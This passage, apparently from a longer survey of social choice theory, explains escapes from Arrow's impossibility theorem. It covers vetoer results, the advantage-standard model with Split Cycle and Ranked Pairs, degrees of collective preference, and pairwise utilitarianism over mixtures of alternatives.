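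With four alternatives this approach fails. Suppose three voters submit x > y > z > w, w > x > y > z and z > w > x > y. Everyone prefers x to y, while majorities prefer y to z, z to w, and w to x. The Pareto principle requires x to rank strictly above y. In a weak order, every other alternative is then strictly below x or strictly above y. If we never rank against a majority, z cannot be above y, so it is below x. But then w must be below x or above z, and a majority opposes each.

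Baigent's theorem generalises this. With at least four alternatives, any rule that satisfies weak IIA and the Pareto principle and always returns a weak order has a vetoer. Baigent stated the theorem for three alternatives, but Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly pointed out in 2000 that it needs four.

Holliday and Pacuit show that there can be only one vetoer. Suppose there were two, one submitting x > y > z and the other z > x > y, and everyone else also preferred x to y. Then the group ranking puts x strictly above y, so it must put z strictly below x or strictly above y. But the second vetoer blocks x > z, and the first blocks z > y. Therefore, no rule that treats all voters alike can meet these conditions.

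### Advantage and standard

Weakening either transitivity or independence alone still leaves vetoers. Holliday and Kelley weaken both, using their advantage-standard model. In this model, the advantage of x over y depends only on how voters rank x against y, and the advantage of y over x is its negative. The standard is a nonnegative number that may depend on all the voters' other opinions. Society ranks x strictly above y exactly when the advantage of x over y exceeds the standard.

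IIA corresponds to a standard that is always the same. The following two profiles, which differ only in voter 2's ranking of a against c, suggest why it should vary:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | a > b > c | b > a > c | c > a > b | a > b > c |
| Second profile | a > b > c | b > c > a | c > a > b | cycle |

In both profiles, a beats b by two votes to one. In the first profile, society can reasonably rank a above b. In the second, which is Condorcet's, a rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike can rank a above b only if it also accepts the rest of the cycle. If we measure advantage by the margin of victory, a margin of one is enough in the first profile but not in the second.

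Defenders of IIA can reply with John Patty and Elizabeth Penn's proof that IIA is equivalent to requiring that, when one voter swaps two adjacent alternatives on a ballot, society changes at most its ranking of those two. But the two profiles differ by such a swap, and Holliday and Pacuit argue that it should also affect the verdict on a and b.

A rule fits the model if and only if it satisfies weak IIA and the possible opinions on x and y have a fixed order by strength. Weak IIA alone is not enough, because without a fixed order a change of opinion could help x in one context and hurt it in another.

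Holliday and Kelley show that three known methods fit it, all based on majority margins:

- Gillies covering ranks x above y if a majority prefers x to y and every alternative that a majority prefers to x is also majority-preferred to y.
- Ranked Pairs accepts majority preferences from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle.
- Split Cycle rejects the weakest majority preference in each cycle and accepts all the others.

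The table applies them to an example with four alternatives:

| Majority preference | Margin | Gillies covering | Ranked Pairs | Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c over b | 9 | no | yes | yes |
| a over c | 7 | no | yes | yes |
| d over b | 5 | no | yes | yes |
| d over c | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| b over a | 3 | no | no | no |
| a over d | 1 | no | yes | no |

None of the three methods has a vetoer, and each treats all voters equally and all alternatives equally. Gillies covering is also transitive, so it meets all of Arrow's conditions except completeness and full IIA. Its strict preferences give the path independence that Arrow wanted. It achieves this by leaving many pairs unranked, here five out of six. Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle rank more pairs but guarantee only that their strict preferences contain no cycles. In the table, both put a above c and c above b without putting a above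 b.

With at least four alternatives, a transitive rule that satisfies the Pareto principle and weak IIA must leave some pairs unranked to avoid creating vetoers. Holliday and Kelley prove that if such a rule must declare a tie whenever it withdraws a strict preference, there is a group of vetoers whose shared strict preference for x over y always puts x at least level with y. Gillies covering avoids this by leaving the pair unranked instead.

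Arrow defended completeness by arguing that a society cannot avoid choosing. Holliday and Kelley reply that a group can choose among the unbeaten alternatives even if some pairs are unranked, and that a complete ranking with ties does not guarantee a single winner either.

Holliday and Pacuit go further and argue for Split Cycle in particular. They replace IIA with a condition they call Coherent IIA. If x beats y, then x must still beat y in any profile with the same opinions on x and y in which the other majority margins are the same or smaller, or in which some other candidates have dropped out. They combine this with five milder conditions, such as treating voters alike and always leaving someone unbeaten. Split Cycle meets all six, and if x beats y under any other method that meets them, x also beats y under Split Cycle.

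These conditions also limit spoilers. If candidate a is unbeaten without candidate b in the race, and no majority prefers b to a, then a remains unbeaten when b enters.

### Degrees of preference

A collective ranking could also record how strongly the group favours x over y. In *Sophisticated Preference Aggregation* (Sanver and Selçuk, 2007), voters submit rankings without ties, and the rule assigns each pair two weights between 0 and 1, one for each direction, that sum to 1. A weight of 1 for x over y means an outright preference. A mild transitivity condition requires that if the weight of x over y is 1, then x's weight over any z is at least y's weight over z.

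Sanver and Selçuk prove that every rule that satisfies the Pareto principle and IIA is still an oligarchy, in the sense that x has a positive weight over y exactly when some oligarch prefers x. But the oligarchs may share power in many ways. For example, everyone can be an oligarch, with the weight of x over y equal to the proportion of voters who prefer x, which treats all voters alike. If we allow only the weights 0 and 1, there is only one oligarch, a dictator, which is Arrow's theorem.

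The gain is smaller than it looks, because the transitivity condition applies only when some weight is 1. Three voters could use a rule that gives x a weight of 0.9 over y when two of them prefer x, and 0.1 when one does. This rule meets all the conditions, yet in Condorcet's profile it gives A a weight of 0.9 over B, B a weight of 0.9 over C, and C a weight of 0.9 over A. This is almost the same cycle as before, and the group still has to decide what to choose.

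Duddy and Piggins interpret such numbers as degrees of truth. When two of three voters prefer x to y, their proportional rule makes "x is better than y" two-thirds true, while the two Pareto rules leave the pair unranked or tied. A dissenter can keep a statement from being completely true but cannot make it completely false. Duddy and Piggins call this a weak veto and consider it much less objectionable than the veto that Gibbard's oligarchs have.

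Whether a weak veto is possible depends on how transitivity combines degrees. Suppose x is better than y to degree a, and y is better than z to degree b. One version of transitivity requires x to be better than z to at least degree ab. The proportional rule violates this version in Condorcet's profile, where it ranks A over B and B over C to degree 2/3 each, but A over C only to degree 1/3, which is less than 4/9. A weaker version requires only a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative. The proportional rule always satisfies it, because the voters who prefer x to y and those who prefer y to z must overlap in at least a share a + b − 1 of the electorate, and everyone in the overlap prefers x to z.

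Some formulas for combining two positive degrees of preference, such as the product, always give a positive result, while others can give zero. Duddy and Piggins prove that with the first kind, the oligarchs have the full veto. With the second kind, weak oligarchies are possible. If full transitivity is required and every pair must be comparable to some degree, the first kind leads back to a dictator, while the second allows rules that treat all voters alike.

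### Mixing the alternatives

Brandl and Brandt keep IIA and the Pareto principle, drop transitivity, and let the group choose mixtures of the alternatives, such as lotteries or divisions of time or money. They assume that preferences over mixtures are continuous and convex and satisfy a mild symmetry condition. Such preferences have a best element in any closed, bounded and convex set of mixtures, even if the preferences contain cycles.

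Voters may rank the original alternatives in any way, so rules that treat voters alike are possible only if voters' preferences over mixtures follow from these rankings. A voter prefers one mixture to another if a random draw from the first is more likely to rank above a random draw from the second than below it. For example, a voter who ranks A > B > C prefers a mixture of two-thirds A and one-third C to B.

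On this domain, exactly one rule that treats all voters alike satisfies the Pareto principle and IIA. Brandl and Brandt call it pairwise utilitarianism. It compares two mixtures by averaging the majority margins over all pairs of alternatives they might produce. For two unmixed alternatives, this is majority voting.

In their example, 100 delegates vote on four budget proposals:

| Delegates | Ranking |
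|---|---|
| 25 | A > B > C > D |
| 20 | B > A > C > D |
| 45 | C > A > D > B |
| 10 | D > B > C > A |

A beats B by a margin of 40, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10, so every proposal loses to another. The best mixture is one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds C. It ties with each of A, B and C, and beats D by an average margin of 65. If A would spend 40 per cent of the budget on education, B 30 and C 20, the mixture spends 25 per cent. Removing D would not change the choice.

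The cycle among A, B and C remains, but the group no longer has to choose one of them. This only helps where alternatives can be mixed. Budgets are easier to mix than candidates for president, unless voters accept a lottery. The model also excludes diminishing returns and complementary spending between departments, and it lets a single voter have cyclic preferences over mixtures. If voters must instead maximise expected utility in the usual sense, rules that treat voters alike are possible only when each voter sorts the alternatives into two classes, good and bad. The only such rule is then approval voting, which ranks alternatives by the number of voters who consider them good.
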